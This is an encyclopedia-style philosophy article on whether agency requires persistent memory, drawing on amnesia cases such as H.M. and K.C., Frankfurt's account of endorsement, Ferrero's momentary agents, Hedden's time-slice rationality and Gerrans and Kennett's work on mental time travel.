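# Whether agency requires persistent memory

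## Kinds of agency, memory and foresight

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act for one's own goals. Philosophers disagree about how much memory that capacity requires. Some hold that anyone who can foresee the consequences of her options and form a plan she endorses is an agent, even if she will soon forget doing so. Others think agency requires lasting memory, either because an agent must experience her past and future as her own or because a plan is worth little unless the planner stays committed to it. Studies of people with amnesia and some results in decision theory are relevant to this disagreement.

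A hypothetical woman has a brain injury that makes her forget anything new within ten minutes. She walks into her kitchen, smells gas and knows what the smell means. She works out that the gas could ignite and hurt her and the family upstairs. She thinks of running out at once but decides to close the valve first. She finds it stiff, fetches a wrench and shuts the valve. Fifteen minutes later, she remembers none of this.

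She plainly acted, and for a good reason. But she cannot follow it up, learn from it or tell anyone about it the next day. Whether this makes her agency incomplete depends on which kind of agency one means.

### Four grades of agency

Luca Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), declines to define agency because he thinks quick definitions are either uninformative or too broad, but he treats goal-directedness as a necessary feature of it. An agent with a goal behaves in ways that bring her closer to it, or that she believes will do so. She adjusts when she meets an obstacle and stops once she has achieved the goal. Some philosophers require very little more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) that counts even bacteria as minimal agents, since they regulate their interactions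 with their environment in a way that keeps them alive. The standard conception in philosophy is stricter and ties agency to intentional action, which is typically action for a reason.

The woman in the kitchen meets either standard. She kept going when the valve was stiff and put the wrench down once it was shut. She forgot only afterwards, so her forgetting takes nothing away from what she did. But she did need some memory, because if she had forgotten everything after two seconds, she would have reached the toolbox with no idea why she was there. Even simple goal-directed action requires an agent to retain the goal for as long as the action takes, so the dispute about memory is partly about how long memory must last.

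Planning agency is the capacity to decide now what to do later, and to organise further thought and action around that decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of it. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, points out that people can act only in the present, so a month-long project has to consist of steps taken one at a time. Plans connect these steps. According to Ferrero, a plan sets out the steps, ends deliberation, saves the agent from deliberating again, guides and sustains her later actions, and helps her resist temptation. He adds that these functions may be partly independent of one another.

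That last remark matters for the woman with the gas leak. Within her ten minutes she can plan as anyone does, to shut the valve, then open the windows, then telephone. Suppose she also decides to have the pipe inspected on Thursday and writes this on a card. The card preserves the recipe, but it is much less clear that the card closes deliberation, since on Thursday she will read it with no memory of having decided anything. So her plan for Thursday may do only some of what plans usually do.

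Her position also differs from that of most animals. Ferrero suggests that nonhuman animals can carry out long and complex activities only by stringing together short actions in response to local cues, because they seem unable to conceive of the whole. The woman can conceive of a whole kitchen renovation and could draw up a sensible schedule for it, but she has no way to retain the schedule.

Another kind of agency is self-government by motives the agent endorses. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about what moves them. A person can want to have a certain desire and want it to be the one she acts on, and Frankfurt says that she then identifies with it. The woman in the kitchen may have felt both an urge to run and a concern for the family upstairs, and wanted to act on the concern. If endorsement is a relation between her desires at that moment,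 a longer memory seems to add nothing to it.

Bratman thinks that "full-blown agency" requires more. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent's "self-governing policies" have the authority to speak for her. They specify which of her desires count as giving her reasons, and they help to support her identity across time. Self-government is therefore diachronic, meaning that it concerns how her states at different times fit together. The woman may still be able to govern herself in this sense. If she resolved at thirty never to save herself at other people's expense, and the injury came at fifty, the policy may still be in force. But she would have difficulty changing it, because if she came to think it mistaken, her new view would last ten minutes and the old one would return. It is at least an open question whether a policy that someone can no longer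 durably revise still speaks for her.

Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. The woman met the first condition when she stayed for the sake of the family upstairs, but it is harder to say whether she met the second. Ferrero compares a dog that chases someone with a human being who does the same. The dog may have reasons but does not grasp them as reasons, so nobody can sensibly ask it for a justification, whereas we expect one from the human being. The woman could justify her action five minutes after closing the valve but not the next day, although she could still discuss whether it was right if a neighbour told her what she had done. People hold one another responsible for some things they have forgotten, and Walter Glannon, in *The Neuroethics of Memory*, lists responsibility for unremembered actions among the questions that disorders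 of memory raise.

Ferrero asks whether the more complex kinds of agency simply add powers to the simpler kinds, or whether acquiring the new powers transforms the old ones. If they simply add powers, someone who loses the complex kinds keeps the simpler ones unchanged, and the woman's closing of the valve is as complete an action as anyone's. If the new powers transform the old ones, a serious loss of planning might change even her simple actions. The additive view seems natural for an act as short as hers, but it is an assumption, and an argument that moves from one kind of agency to another relies on it.

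### Kinds of memory

Psychologists divide memory into several kinds, and the woman's injury affects them very unevenly.

| Kind of memory | What it keeps | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Working | What a person is attending to, for seconds or minutes | The smell, the goal, the next step |
| Procedural | Motor skills | How to turn a wrench |
| Semantic | Facts and concepts, without the occasion of learning them | Gas burns; this valve feeds the stove |
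| Episodic | Particular events in one's own past, recalled as things one experienced | Finding the leak (soon lost) |
| Prospective | That there is something to do at a later time | Telephoning the gas company tomorrow (soon lost) |
| Commitment | An intention, as something already decided | Being settled on telephoning (soon lost) |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Prospective memory is remembering to perform an intended action, and Scullin and Bugg (2013) give the example of taking one's medication. They studied the error opposite to forgetting, in which people keep performing an action after the intention is finished. Their results supported the idea that a finished intention can come back to mind on its own. So an action can come to mind as something to do when the person has no current decision to do it.

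Commitment memory is meant to preserve a decision already made. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, Thor Grünbaum describes someone who stops assembling a piece of furniture, has lunch and then carries on without reconsidering whether to build it. Grünbaum argues that this person does not merely recall a fact about his earlier decision: "I do not represent my commitment. Rather, I am committed." The conference abstract *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) likewise claims that semantic and episodic memory are not enough to retain a commitment to a future action. Whether commitment memory is a separate kind of memory is still disputed, and psychologists' usual lists of memory types do not settle the question.

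"Persistent memory" here means information that an agent stores during one stretch of activity and can still use after an interruption or a reset. It covers every kind in the table except working memory. By this definition, the woman has a great deal of persistent memory. She knows her language, her trade, her sister's name and the smell of gas, all of which she learned before the injury, but she can no longer add to this store. Her case can therefore show, at most, that agency does not require forming new persistent memories. Because her foresight drew on decades of older ones, her case cannot show that an agent could do without persistent memory altogether.

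Two real patients have shaped the discussion. One was Henry Molaison (1926–2008), known as H.M., who had surgery on both medial temporal lobes in 1953 to relieve his epilepsy. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that afterwards he could hold information for about 30 seconds but could not store it in long-term memory. *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders* reports that he kept his working and procedural memory, and *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* adds that he could still hold conversations and answer questions about facts he had learned long before.

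K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus, which is vital for forming memories, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as unable to re-experience or imagine events in his own life, although his working memory, intellect and most of his earlier knowledge survived. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* recounts that when the neuroscientist Endel Tulving asked him what he would do the next day, K.C. could not answer and called his state of mind "blank".

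H.M.'s case provided the first prominent evidence that the medial temporal lobe is important for conscious memory, while K.C.'s provided evidence that semantic and episodic memory are distinct, as *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease* explains. K.C. could learn new facts, though slowly, unlike the woman in the kitchen, who keeps nothing new.

Foresight is representing what would follow from each option before choosing, and there are two ways to do it. One is to reason from facts: gas burns, the stove has a pilot light, so there may be a fire. The other is to imagine the scene, perhaps with oneself in it. Psychologists call it mental time travel when a person imagines herself, from the inside, in a past or possible future situation. The woman needed only to reason from facts to see that she should close the valve. Someone who can't picture tomorrow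 may still be able to reason about it, so we can't tell from K.C.'s blank answer whether he could.

### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that agency needs memory can mean at least four different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims about how autonomy depends on personal relationships. The weaker claim, which most traditional accounts can accept, is that people need relationships to become and remain autonomous. The much stronger claim is that relationships are part of what autonomy is. Memory, likewise, could be something agents need to become and remain agents, or it could be part of what agency is.

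On the strongest reading, memory is conceptually required because it is part of what the capacity is, so no possible agent could have the capacity without it. Something like this is plausible for planning over long periods. If planning includes resuming a project without deciding again, the decision has to persist somehow in the meantime. This does not show that it must be stored in the planner's own head.

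A weaker reading is that humans, given the brains they have, cannot exercise the capacity without the memory, though a differently built agent might. Another weaker reading is that people need a kind of memory to acquire a capacity but not to exercise it afterwards. H.M.'s knowledge fits this pattern, since he could no longer learn new facts after his operation but still used the ones he already knew. A third possibility is that memory may be helpful without being necessary.

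In practice, it takes some care to distinguish acquiring knowledge from using it. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* discusses P.S., a woman whose hippocampus was damaged by lack of oxygen when she was 40. She scored at the bottom of the scale on tests of episodic memory and close to normal on general knowledge and vocabulary. But she had learned that material decades before the damage, so her scores show only that she could use knowledge she already had.

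People injured in infancy provide a better test. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes three young patients of Vargha-Khadem and colleagues whose hippocampus was damaged very early in life, in two cases at birth. They had great difficulty remembering particular events, yet they reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge. People can apparently learn a normal range of facts with severely impaired episodic memory. But because these patients' episodic memory was impaired rather than completely absent, their cases do not establish that they could have learned those facts without any.

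### Craver's hypothesis and his method

Carl Craver, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, has given the claim about episodic memory a general form, which he calls the episodic necessity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, episodic memory is necessary for agency because it is necessary for some capacity that agency requires. The hypothesis is a template that becomes a definite claim only when someone names the capacity, which might be imagining one's future, telling the story of one's life or making moral judgments.

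Glannon argues that rational and moral agency require working and prospective memory, both of which rely on episodic and semantic memory. He also states explicitly that episodic memory is necessary for agency and identity. Yet he allows that a man who can form no new memories, but whose working memory is intact, may be able to weigh reasons and consent to take part in research. These views are compatible if the man's older episodic memories are sufficient, or if consenting requires less than full rational agency. Whether agency requires memory therefore depends heavily on the kind of memory and the grade of agency in question.

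Craver looks for people who lack the memory but still have the capacity. One clear case refutes the claim that humans cannot have the capacity without the memory. It also refutes the conceptual claim that having one without the other is impossible, since whatever is actual is possible. It does not show that the memory is unhelpful, or that the person did not need it earlier in life to acquire the capacity. Craver's WashU publication list includes studies with colleagues on moral judgment (2016) and on constructing narratives (2017). According to the 2017 study's title, the ability to construct narratives is intact in episodic amnesia.

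The method works much less well in the other direction. If a patient lacks both the memory and the capacity, the memory loss may have caused the loss of the capacity, but so may another part of the injury. K.C.'s lesions, for example, were widespread and reached the amygdala and thalamus as well as the hippocampus. A defender of the hypothesis therefore needs more than a list of things that amnesic patients cannot do.

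Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the patient retained traces of episodic memory, or that he passed the test by a different route from the one healthy people take. The second reply is a large concession, because a capacity that people can exercise by another route does not strictly require the usual one. Defenders can also give up the refuted version and name a different capacity, so the method can refute individual versions of the hypothesis but not the template they share.

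For some capacities, the search for a counterexample may fail. K.C. could not imagine events in his own future, and if his loss of episodic memory caused that inability, the first half of the argument holds for mental time travel. A critic would then have to reject the second half by denying that an agent must be able to imagine her future to act for the sake of it. That question cannot be settled by patients' test scores alone, because it depends on what agency is and on whether reasoning from facts, of the kind that led the woman to the valve, gives an agent all the foresight she needs.

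## The view that foresight and an endorsed plan are enough

On one view, the woman in the kitchen was a complete agent during those ten minutes, even though she forgot afterwards, because whether someone is an agent at a time depends only on what she can think and do at that time. The view combines ideas that several philosophers developed separately and for different purposes. One of them, Ferrero, thinks it leaves out something important.

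### Five conditions

According to this view, a person is an agent at a given time if, at that time, she:

1. represents at least two things she could do,
2. foresees what would follow from each,
3. ranks those outcomes by what she values,
4. settles on a plan for reaching the one she prefers, and
5. endorses the plan and the motive behind it.

These conditions are meant to be sufficient for agency, not necessary. An infant may be an agent in a weaker sense without meeting all of them.

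Someone who blinks at a flash does not meet the first condition, because she has nothing to decide. Without foresight, the woman might have turned the valve because its handle was red and saved her family by luck. Without values, she could have predicted an explosion and been indifferent to it. She also needed a plan, because shutting a stiff valve takes several steps in the right order, and she could have preferred closing it to running away without having worked out those steps. She might then have stood there and done neither.

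The fifth condition is harder to justify. A person who meets the first four already acts intelligently for the sake of something she wants, so it is unclear what her approval adds.

### Endorsement

Frankfurt answers that people can act on desires they would rather not act on. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he says that a person has a second-order desire when they want to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition when they want that desire to be the one they act on.

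Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to have the craving, but no second-order volition in its favour, since he does not want it to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton", though a wanton may reason very well. He compares two addicts who both give in to the drug every time. The first hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. The second may also have conflicting desires, and he may deliberate carefully about how to obtain the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. He could meet the first four conditions, but he fails the fifth because he takes no side among his motives.

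The first addict also shows that the fifth condition needs careful wording. He endorses abstaining but takes the drug, and Frankfurt counts him as a person whose will is not free. To govern herself, an agent must act on the plan she endorses, not just have one.

An addict can hate his craving tonight even if he will later forget the whole evening. Frankfurt's account therefore fits the view that agency depends on the present, though he did not design it for that purpose.

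The best-known objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the addict's craving does not count as his own until he approves of it, it is unclear why his wish to be free of the craving should count as his own without further approval. He might need a third-order desire to approve of the second, then a fourth, and so on without end.

Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series of higher-order desires without stopping at an arbitrary point. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to want this, Frankfurt thinks he can properly say that the question does not arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders.

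Watson found Frankfurt's appeal to "decisive" commitment arbitrary because it seemed to mean only a refusal to form any higher-order desires, as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt later conceded that his notion had been "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks that Frankfurt did stop the regress, but without establishing sufficient grounds for personhood.

In later work Frankfurt treated identification as a decision. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he compared it to checking a sum repeatedly and eventually deciding that no further checking is warranted. He also held, according to the notes, that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it. Identification in this later sense therefore differs slightly from endorsement, which involves approval.

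Unlike the earlier account, the comparison with the sum bears on memory, because a decision to stop checking normally lasts. The woman in the kitchen could add up a column of figures, satisfy herself that the total was right, forget, and add it up again. The comparison fits two readings of what a decision must do. If it has to settle the question only at the time, she identifies with her motives as fully as anyone. If it has to keep the question settled, she does not. The second reading is close to Bratman's claim that endorsement rests on lasting policies.

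Watson's other worry is about where second-order desires come from. He asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to be content, might also have effective second-order volitions. If their conditioning means that they do not govern themselves, then self-government depends partly on a person's history, not only on her state at one time. This is a problem for the view, but it does not show that agency requires memory, because a woman brainwashed at twenty has that history whether or not she remembers it.

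### Agents that exist for a moment

Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, examines how much agency depends on lasting through time by imagining "pure momentary agents". Unlike an agent who forgets but still exists the next day, these agents exist only for a moment, act only in that moment and care only about what is happening in it. He defines a moment as the shortest interval in which such an agent can perform a basic action.

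Ferrero then supposes that these agents, who still exist only for a moment, can also understand, predict and care about the distant effects of what they do. Such an agent could plant an acorn for the sake of the people who will sit under the oak. It could also choose its action expecting that other agents will later water the seedling. Ferrero credits it with a "minimal planning ability" because it can see how a series of steps fits together and choose its own step accordingly.

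He calls these plans "ballistic" because the agent sets something going and cannot steer it afterwards. He points out that we already talk about plans this way when we say that a Mars rover's landing did not go according to plan, even though nobody controls the landing directly. The card on which the woman wrote down Thursday's pipe inspection is a plan of this sort, since whoever reads it on Thursday may or may not carry it out.

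Ferrero contrasts the momentary agent with a pigeon pecking at seeds. The pigeon lasts much longer, and its foraging feeds it for some time afterwards, but it may have no idea of the afternoon as a whole. So an agent can last through time without any conception of the future. More importantly here, an agent can in principle conceive of the future and care about it without being there for it.

Ferrero holds that people can act only in the present, and he extends this point to what they stand for. Whether a person's values guide her now depends on whether she accepts them now, even if she has held them for years. In this respect the woman with amnesia is in the same position as everyone else.

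They still differ greatly. Ferrero notes that adults ordinarily accept their earlier commitments by default, tacitly and without reflection. The woman can accept an earlier commitment only if she learns about it from an outside source.

Ferrero does not conclude that foresight and a plan are enough for human agency. A momentary agent has no guarantee that later agents will cooperate, or do so for the reasons it had in mind, so its project may succeed only by accident. He thinks that for success not to be accidental, an agent must persist, and its later selves must accept a standpoint they share with the earlier ones.

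The defender can accept all of this, since a person who posts a letter is still the agent of posting it even though she cannot control what happens to it in the mail. But this reply shows only that the woman is the agent of closing the valve and writing the card, not of a year-long renovation that a succession of her later selves happens to complete.

### Rationality at a time

Some philosophers think that rationality, too, depends only on a person's present state. Brian Hedden defends two claims in *Time-Slice Rationality*. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that you should treat your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Your past can still affect what you ought to think, but only through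 what remains of it in your mind now. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position.

Hedden's first argument uses a science-fiction case. A machine scans a woman in New York, vaporises her, and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But if the one in Los Angeles then learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without first settling whether she is the original woman.

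His second argument is that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective on the world, which consists of one's present mental state. He illustrates it with a case from Frank Arntzenius. A traveller reaches the city of Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on the toss of a fair coin. If she goes by sea, the city's guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as she enters. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way she is certain of her route. Once inside, she knows she would have the same memories either way, so it seems her confidence that she came by the mountains should fall to one half.

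Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating beliefs, however, people should change their degrees of belief only when they learn something. The traveller has learned nothing relevant on entering the city, so under that rule she should remain certain. Hedden concludes that the rule is wrong, and that the traveller's present evidence settles what she should believe.

Critics of Hedden use a betting argument. Suppose a gambler is 50% confident of a claim E, and 75% confident of another claim H supposing E is true. But if he learns E, he will be only 65% confident of H, which violates conditionalisation. A bookmaker pays him a cent to take two bets. He wins $25 on the first if E and H are both true and loses $75 if E is true and H is false, and the bet is void if E is false. He wins $5 on the second if E is true and loses $5 if it is false. Both bets look fair to him.

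If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker pays him another cent to take a third bet, on which he loses $35 if H is true and wins $65 if it is false. At 65% confidence in H, this bet also looks fair. But his bets now add up to a loss of $5, whether or not E and H are true.

Hedden replies that two people can each choose sensibly and end up with a result that both dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the gambler's earlier and later selves are in the same situation, and the critic assumes without argument that one person's selves must do better than two people would. The reply seems fair as a defence of the gambler's rationality at each moment. But he still loses $5, so a person can be rational at every moment, in Hedden's sense, and still do predictably badly over time.

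This paper deals only with belief, but in his book *Reasons without Persons* Hedden states the view for rationality in general. The view implies that the woman's decision to close the valve was rational given what she believed and wanted then, and that forgetting the decision did not make it less rational, which is hard to dispute.

Time-slice rationality gives the defender a reply to anyone who says that the woman's choices are defective because they do not fit with her past ones, but it does not establish that she is an agent. Hedden asks what someone ought to think or do, which assumes that there is someone there to do it. A critic could accept everything said about the gambler and the traveller and still insist that the norms of rationality apply only to a being that lasts and remembers.

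### Long projects as a series of present choices

People finish long projects, which looks like a counterexample to any view on which only the present matters. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which seems to need a stable intention or commitment to an area of study.

In 2025 the philosopher Chandra Sripada proposed a model of human agency that might explain such projects without intentions of that kind. As the conference abstract *Beyond Deliberation* summarises it, people consult their representations of value at each decision, and intentions explain little. The student enrols again each autumn because the degree still looks worth having. Her choices form a pattern because her situation and values stay much the same. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* calls this a "proximal" account,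 meaning that every decision is about what to do at the next choice point.

Versions of this idea in cognitive neuroscience use reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from the rewards its actions bring. In the "model-based" kind, the agent has a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to look ahead. The rule for choosing an action is:

a\* = argmaxₐ E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a ]

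Here s is the present state, which includes everything about the situation that the agent takes into account, and a is an action open to it now. The rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the benefits minus the costs at the first, second and third steps from now. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. E is the expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole bracket is the total the agent can expect given its present state and the action it is considering, assuming it chooses well at later steps. "Argmaxₐ" means "the action a for which this total is highest", and a\* is that action.

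Suppose a man needs three days to build a bookcase. Each day's work takes 1 unit of effort, the finished bookcase is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. If he starts today, the net values for the three days are −1, −1 and 9, because he finishes the bookcase on the third day. With discounting, the total is −1 − 0.9 + 7.29, or 5.39. If he starts tomorrow instead, the total is 0.9 × 5.39, or about 4.85, so he starts today.

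The next morning he works it out again. Carrying on is now worth 7.1 and a day off about 6.4, so he carries on, and on the third day the figures are 9 and 8.1. He finishes the bookcase without ever consulting a decision to build it. Each morning he only needs to see how much of it is built, and to know what finishing it will take and what it will be worth. The woman in the kitchen could do the same with a half-built bookcase in her garage. But some tasks leave no visible trace of progress, and she could not do those from present information alone.

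Experiments support the idea that people look ahead in this way. The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* describes tasks in which a person's first choice affects which options she is likely to get for her second. If she is using a model, her first choice should change when the experimenters change the second-stage rewards or the chances of reaching them. Researchers often find this in complex choice tasks. The abstract concludes that planning is the simulation of outcomes from future decisions, and that deliberation is therefore part of planning and does not end before planning begins.

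These results are good evidence that people simulate outcomes when they choose. They are much weaker evidence that people complete a degree by repeated simulation alone, because a task with two linked choices is very different from four years of study.

In the model, the man also has little reason to stick to his project when something better comes along. If a friend offers him an outing today worth 1 unit, going out and starting the project tomorrow is worth about 5.85, so he goes. This may be sensible. But people sometimes do unpleasant tasks early in the week when they could easily put them off, and *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* argues that current proximal models cannot explain this. This objection is part of the case for commitment memory.

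Another difficulty is that Sripada's account needs a person's values to be fairly stable. *Beyond Deliberation* describes someone who chooses a career, never reconsiders it, and finds months later that it no longer motivates her. The abstract suggests that her brain replays experiences while she is at rest, and that this gradually changes how much she values the career. If so, the stability that Sripada's account relies on to sustain a long project depends partly on memory, though not on memory of a decision.

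### People who do not identify with their past

Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett hold that moral agents must experience their past and future as their own. Galen Strawson is a difficulty for this view because he says he does not experience his past and future that way. He calls people like himself "episodic". They know that they existed ten years ago, but they have no sense that the self they are now was there then. They are not amnesic, and the term does not refer to episodic memory, which may be excellent in such people.

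Ferrero describes Strawson as holding that a life can be a succession of selves that do not identify with one another, and that people may be better off living that way. Strawson thinks that stronger unity, especially when organised around a single life story, can do more harm than good. Ferrero agrees that people can choose how far to integrate their lives, but he doubts that integration tends to be harmful.

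If Strawson describes himself accurately, a person can deliberate, write books and keep appointments without feeling continuous with his past. This would refute the claim that agency requires such a feeling. But it shows little about whether agency requires memory, since episodic people still remember what they have agreed to do. We also can't be sure how much Strawson's report of his experience reveals about what his mind relies on when he acts.

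Kathinka Evers argues that severe amnesia, as in Korsakoff's syndrome, need not dissolve the self. In her view, the many people who think it does are confusing what a person can know about herself, which depends partly on memory, with what makes her a self. Just as the past is there whether or not anyone remembers it, Evers thinks the self is there whether or not it remembers. If a self is whatever is aware of being a subject of experience, even a person with the most extreme amnesia can have one. Evers adds that denying this also excludes such people socially, because many legal and moral rights depend on being a self.

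A philosopher who thinks that a self partly consists of connections between memories will reject the comparison with the past, because on that view a self can disappear when the connections do. Evers's distinction is still useful to someone who rejects her account of the self. The woman in the kitchen cannot say the next day what she did, and that is a gap in what she knows. It takes a further argument to show that anything was missing from what she was when she did it.

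A being could also be a self in Evers's sense without being an agent. Someone might be aware of herself as a subject of experience but unable to compare two options. Evers's argument establishes that there is a subject to which the five conditions can apply, but not that the subject meets them.

### Whether the conditions admit too much

A chess program represents its legal moves, computes the replies, scores the resulting positions and selects a line of play. It appears to meet the first four conditions. Even a thermostat that receives a weather forecast might meet them. It "predicts" a frost at six in the morning, compares heating the house now with heating it later, and adopts the schedule that keeps the temperature closest to its setting at the lowest cost. Most people would hesitate to call the thermostat an agent in any sense that matters morally.

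One response is that neither device values anything. The thermostat's setting is a number that its owner chose, and nothing is at stake for the thermostat if the house gets cold. This seems right, but it means that the third condition requires more than a ranking. The defender then has to explain what makes a ranking count as valuing, and nothing in the five conditions settles this.

The other response is that both devices are wantons, since neither has any attitude towards the scores that drive it. But engineers could easily add a second routine that checks the thermostat's setting against a list of permitted settings and overrides it if it isn't on the list. The device would then have a state that governs its other states, but it still wouldn't care about anything. Watson makes a similar point about people, arguing that a hierarchy of desires only moves wantonness up a level unless the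 person also cares about the higher-order desires.

The conditions count too many things as agents if "values" and "endorses" have only a thin, structural meaning. But this doesn't show that memory is the missing condition, because a thermostat with a complete record of every night since its installation would be no closer to caring about the temperature or approving of its own setting.

### How long the present has to be

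The five conditions are supposed to hold at a single moment, but deliberation takes time. Ferrero compares his foresighted momentary agents to Bratman's "frictionless deliberators", imaginary beings who carry out complex reasoning instantly and without effort. He acknowledges that this is an idealisation, as human beings cannot reason this way. He suggests that a person's immediate control over her mind lasts for roughly what William James called the specious present, the short interval that she experiences as now, which is too short for deciding anything complicated.

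Podgorski (2016) raises a related objection to Hedden. People can reason well or badly, and the standards for reasoning well seem to apply to the whole process rather than to any single moment of it. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided that they derive from more basic requirements on a person's state at a given moment.

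Whoever is right about the norms, the woman in the kitchen needed working memory both to deliberate and to remember her goal. To compare running out with closing the valve, she had to keep the first option in mind while she considered the second. On this view, then, "at one time" must mean something like "within one stretch of thought and action", which for her lasted about ten minutes.

A critic can use this concession to argue that if a ten-minute decision requires ten minutes of memory, then a year-long project seems to require a year of memory, and the defender has no principled cutoff between the two. The best reply is that memory serves a different purpose in each case. Without working memory, the woman could not compare her options at all, so she would not meet the five conditions even briefly. She can still meet them today if she has forgotten last month, though she loses control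 over projects that last longer than a day. That loss is serious, but she still has agency each day.

The view also assumes that the agent has already learned some things, as the woman has learned that gas burns. To use the choice rule, the agent must already have a model of what its actions lead to and some idea of what the results are worth. In reinforcement learning, it acquires these by acting, comparing the outcome with what it expected, and correcting the expectation for next time.

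In principle, an agent could have the knowledge without having learned it. Hedden's duplicate in Los Angeles would step out of the machine already knowing that gas burns, although she had existed for only a second. She could smell a leak and immediately decide to close a valve. So foresight requires the agent to have the information now, but not to have acquired it in the past. Humans have no such machine, so their information has to come from lasting memories.

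## The view that agents must experience a past and future as their own

The woman in the kitchen could choose well from facts alone, but other decisions depend more on what it would be like to live with the outcome. A man wondering whether to end his marriage can list what he knows about the rent, the children's school and his pension, and still be undecided. He may make up his mind only when he imagines eating breakfast alone in the new flat and notices how he feels about it.

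In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), Gerrans and Kennett argue that people who cannot "feel the future" in this way have less of a self to project into it, and that this weakens their agency. They allow that the loss can be a matter of degree. In 2009, Kennett and Steve Matthews argued that people who lose this ability also lose some of their capacity for planning and self-control, and with it part of what the law requires for a guilty mind.

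### Feeling the future

In this debate, mental time travel means more than thinking about the past or future. Fileva and Tresan (2019), who reject Gerrans and Kennett's view, identify three features of it in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*. It is an activity, so having a flashback after a trauma does not count. It is experiential, so one has to remember saying something, not just that one said it. It is also autobiographical. If someone saw a blue wall yesterday and a patch of blue now comes back to her, this counts only if she recalls herself looking at the wall.

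Sorrentino Marques (2018), in *Does moral responsibility require mental time travel?*, quotes Gerrans and Kennett's account of how mental time travel helps people decide. A person first simulates a future experience, such as the view from a mountaintop or the taste of taro, and then responds emotionally to the simulation, which guides her choice. Gerrans and Kennett call the second step "dynamic evaluation".

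Gerrans and Kennett's argument in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency* concerns keeping decisions as well as making them. They say that people who commit themselves to something give their later selves reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that mental time travel makes those reasons salient enough to compete with immediate desires. Suppose a woman signs up for early-morning swimming because she expects to feel better by the summer. At six o'clock on a dark morning, the warmth of her bed is more vivid than the summer, but she can remember why she signed up and imagine how she will feel. If she knew only that someone with her name had enrolled in a course, the reason would presumably motivate her less.

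Vicentini de Medeiros (2018), in *Undoing one's past*, points to another part of their case, that people can travel mentally in time at will. A teacher revising last year's course can recall a class that went badly, imagine it with one exercise changed, and see how she feels about the result. A creature that had such scenes only when something triggered them could not use them to plan.

This is a persuasive description of how most people make and keep decisions, but it does not show that nobody could do so in another way. The swimmer might get up because she trusts the note on her alarm clock. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that K.C., who could not imagine his own future at all, was about as willing as healthy people to wait for a larger reward. Gerrans and Kennett can answer that K.C. was still an agent, only less of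 one. But unless they specify which decisions they expect to be impaired and by how much, it is hard to see what evidence would count against them.

Sorrentino Marques defends a more modest claim, about only what makes someone responsible for a particular action. She adopts John Martin Fischer's view that the agent needs "guidance control". An agent has it if the process that produces her action is her own and would have led her to act differently had her reasons been moderately different. Sorrentino Marques thinks a rudimentary form of mental time travel, "implicit prospection", helps explain how people meet Fischer's requirements, but she does not make mental time travel a further requirement.

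Her evidence comes partly from people with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognise faces, although some still react emotionally to familiar ones. Gerrans and David Sander suggest that such a person could probably choose companions for a future dinner from a list of names, guided by a feeling without knowing its source. If that counts as feeling the future, a person might feel the future without picturing anything, and K.C.'s blank answer about the next day would not show that he couldn't.

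### The amnesic judge

In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, a short reply to their critics, Gerrans and Kennett imagine a judge with episodic amnesia who cannot travel mentally in time. She knows the law, reasons well, and decides each case competently, but then forgets having decided it. If the same or a similar matter comes before her again, she works through the arguments afresh and reaches the correct decision again, so her rulings are consistent from year to year. They expect many people to say that she is a competent judge.

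The same woman then has to decide whether to get divorced, whether to retire to another country and how to invest her savings. She has access to all the relevant facts. One morning she wakes up in Malaysia and asks why she is there and where her family are. She is there because she decided to get divorced, give her money to her children and move overseas. She understands this when it is explained, but she has no sense that the decision was hers rather than someone else's. Gerrans and Kennett ask whether she is a full moral agent.

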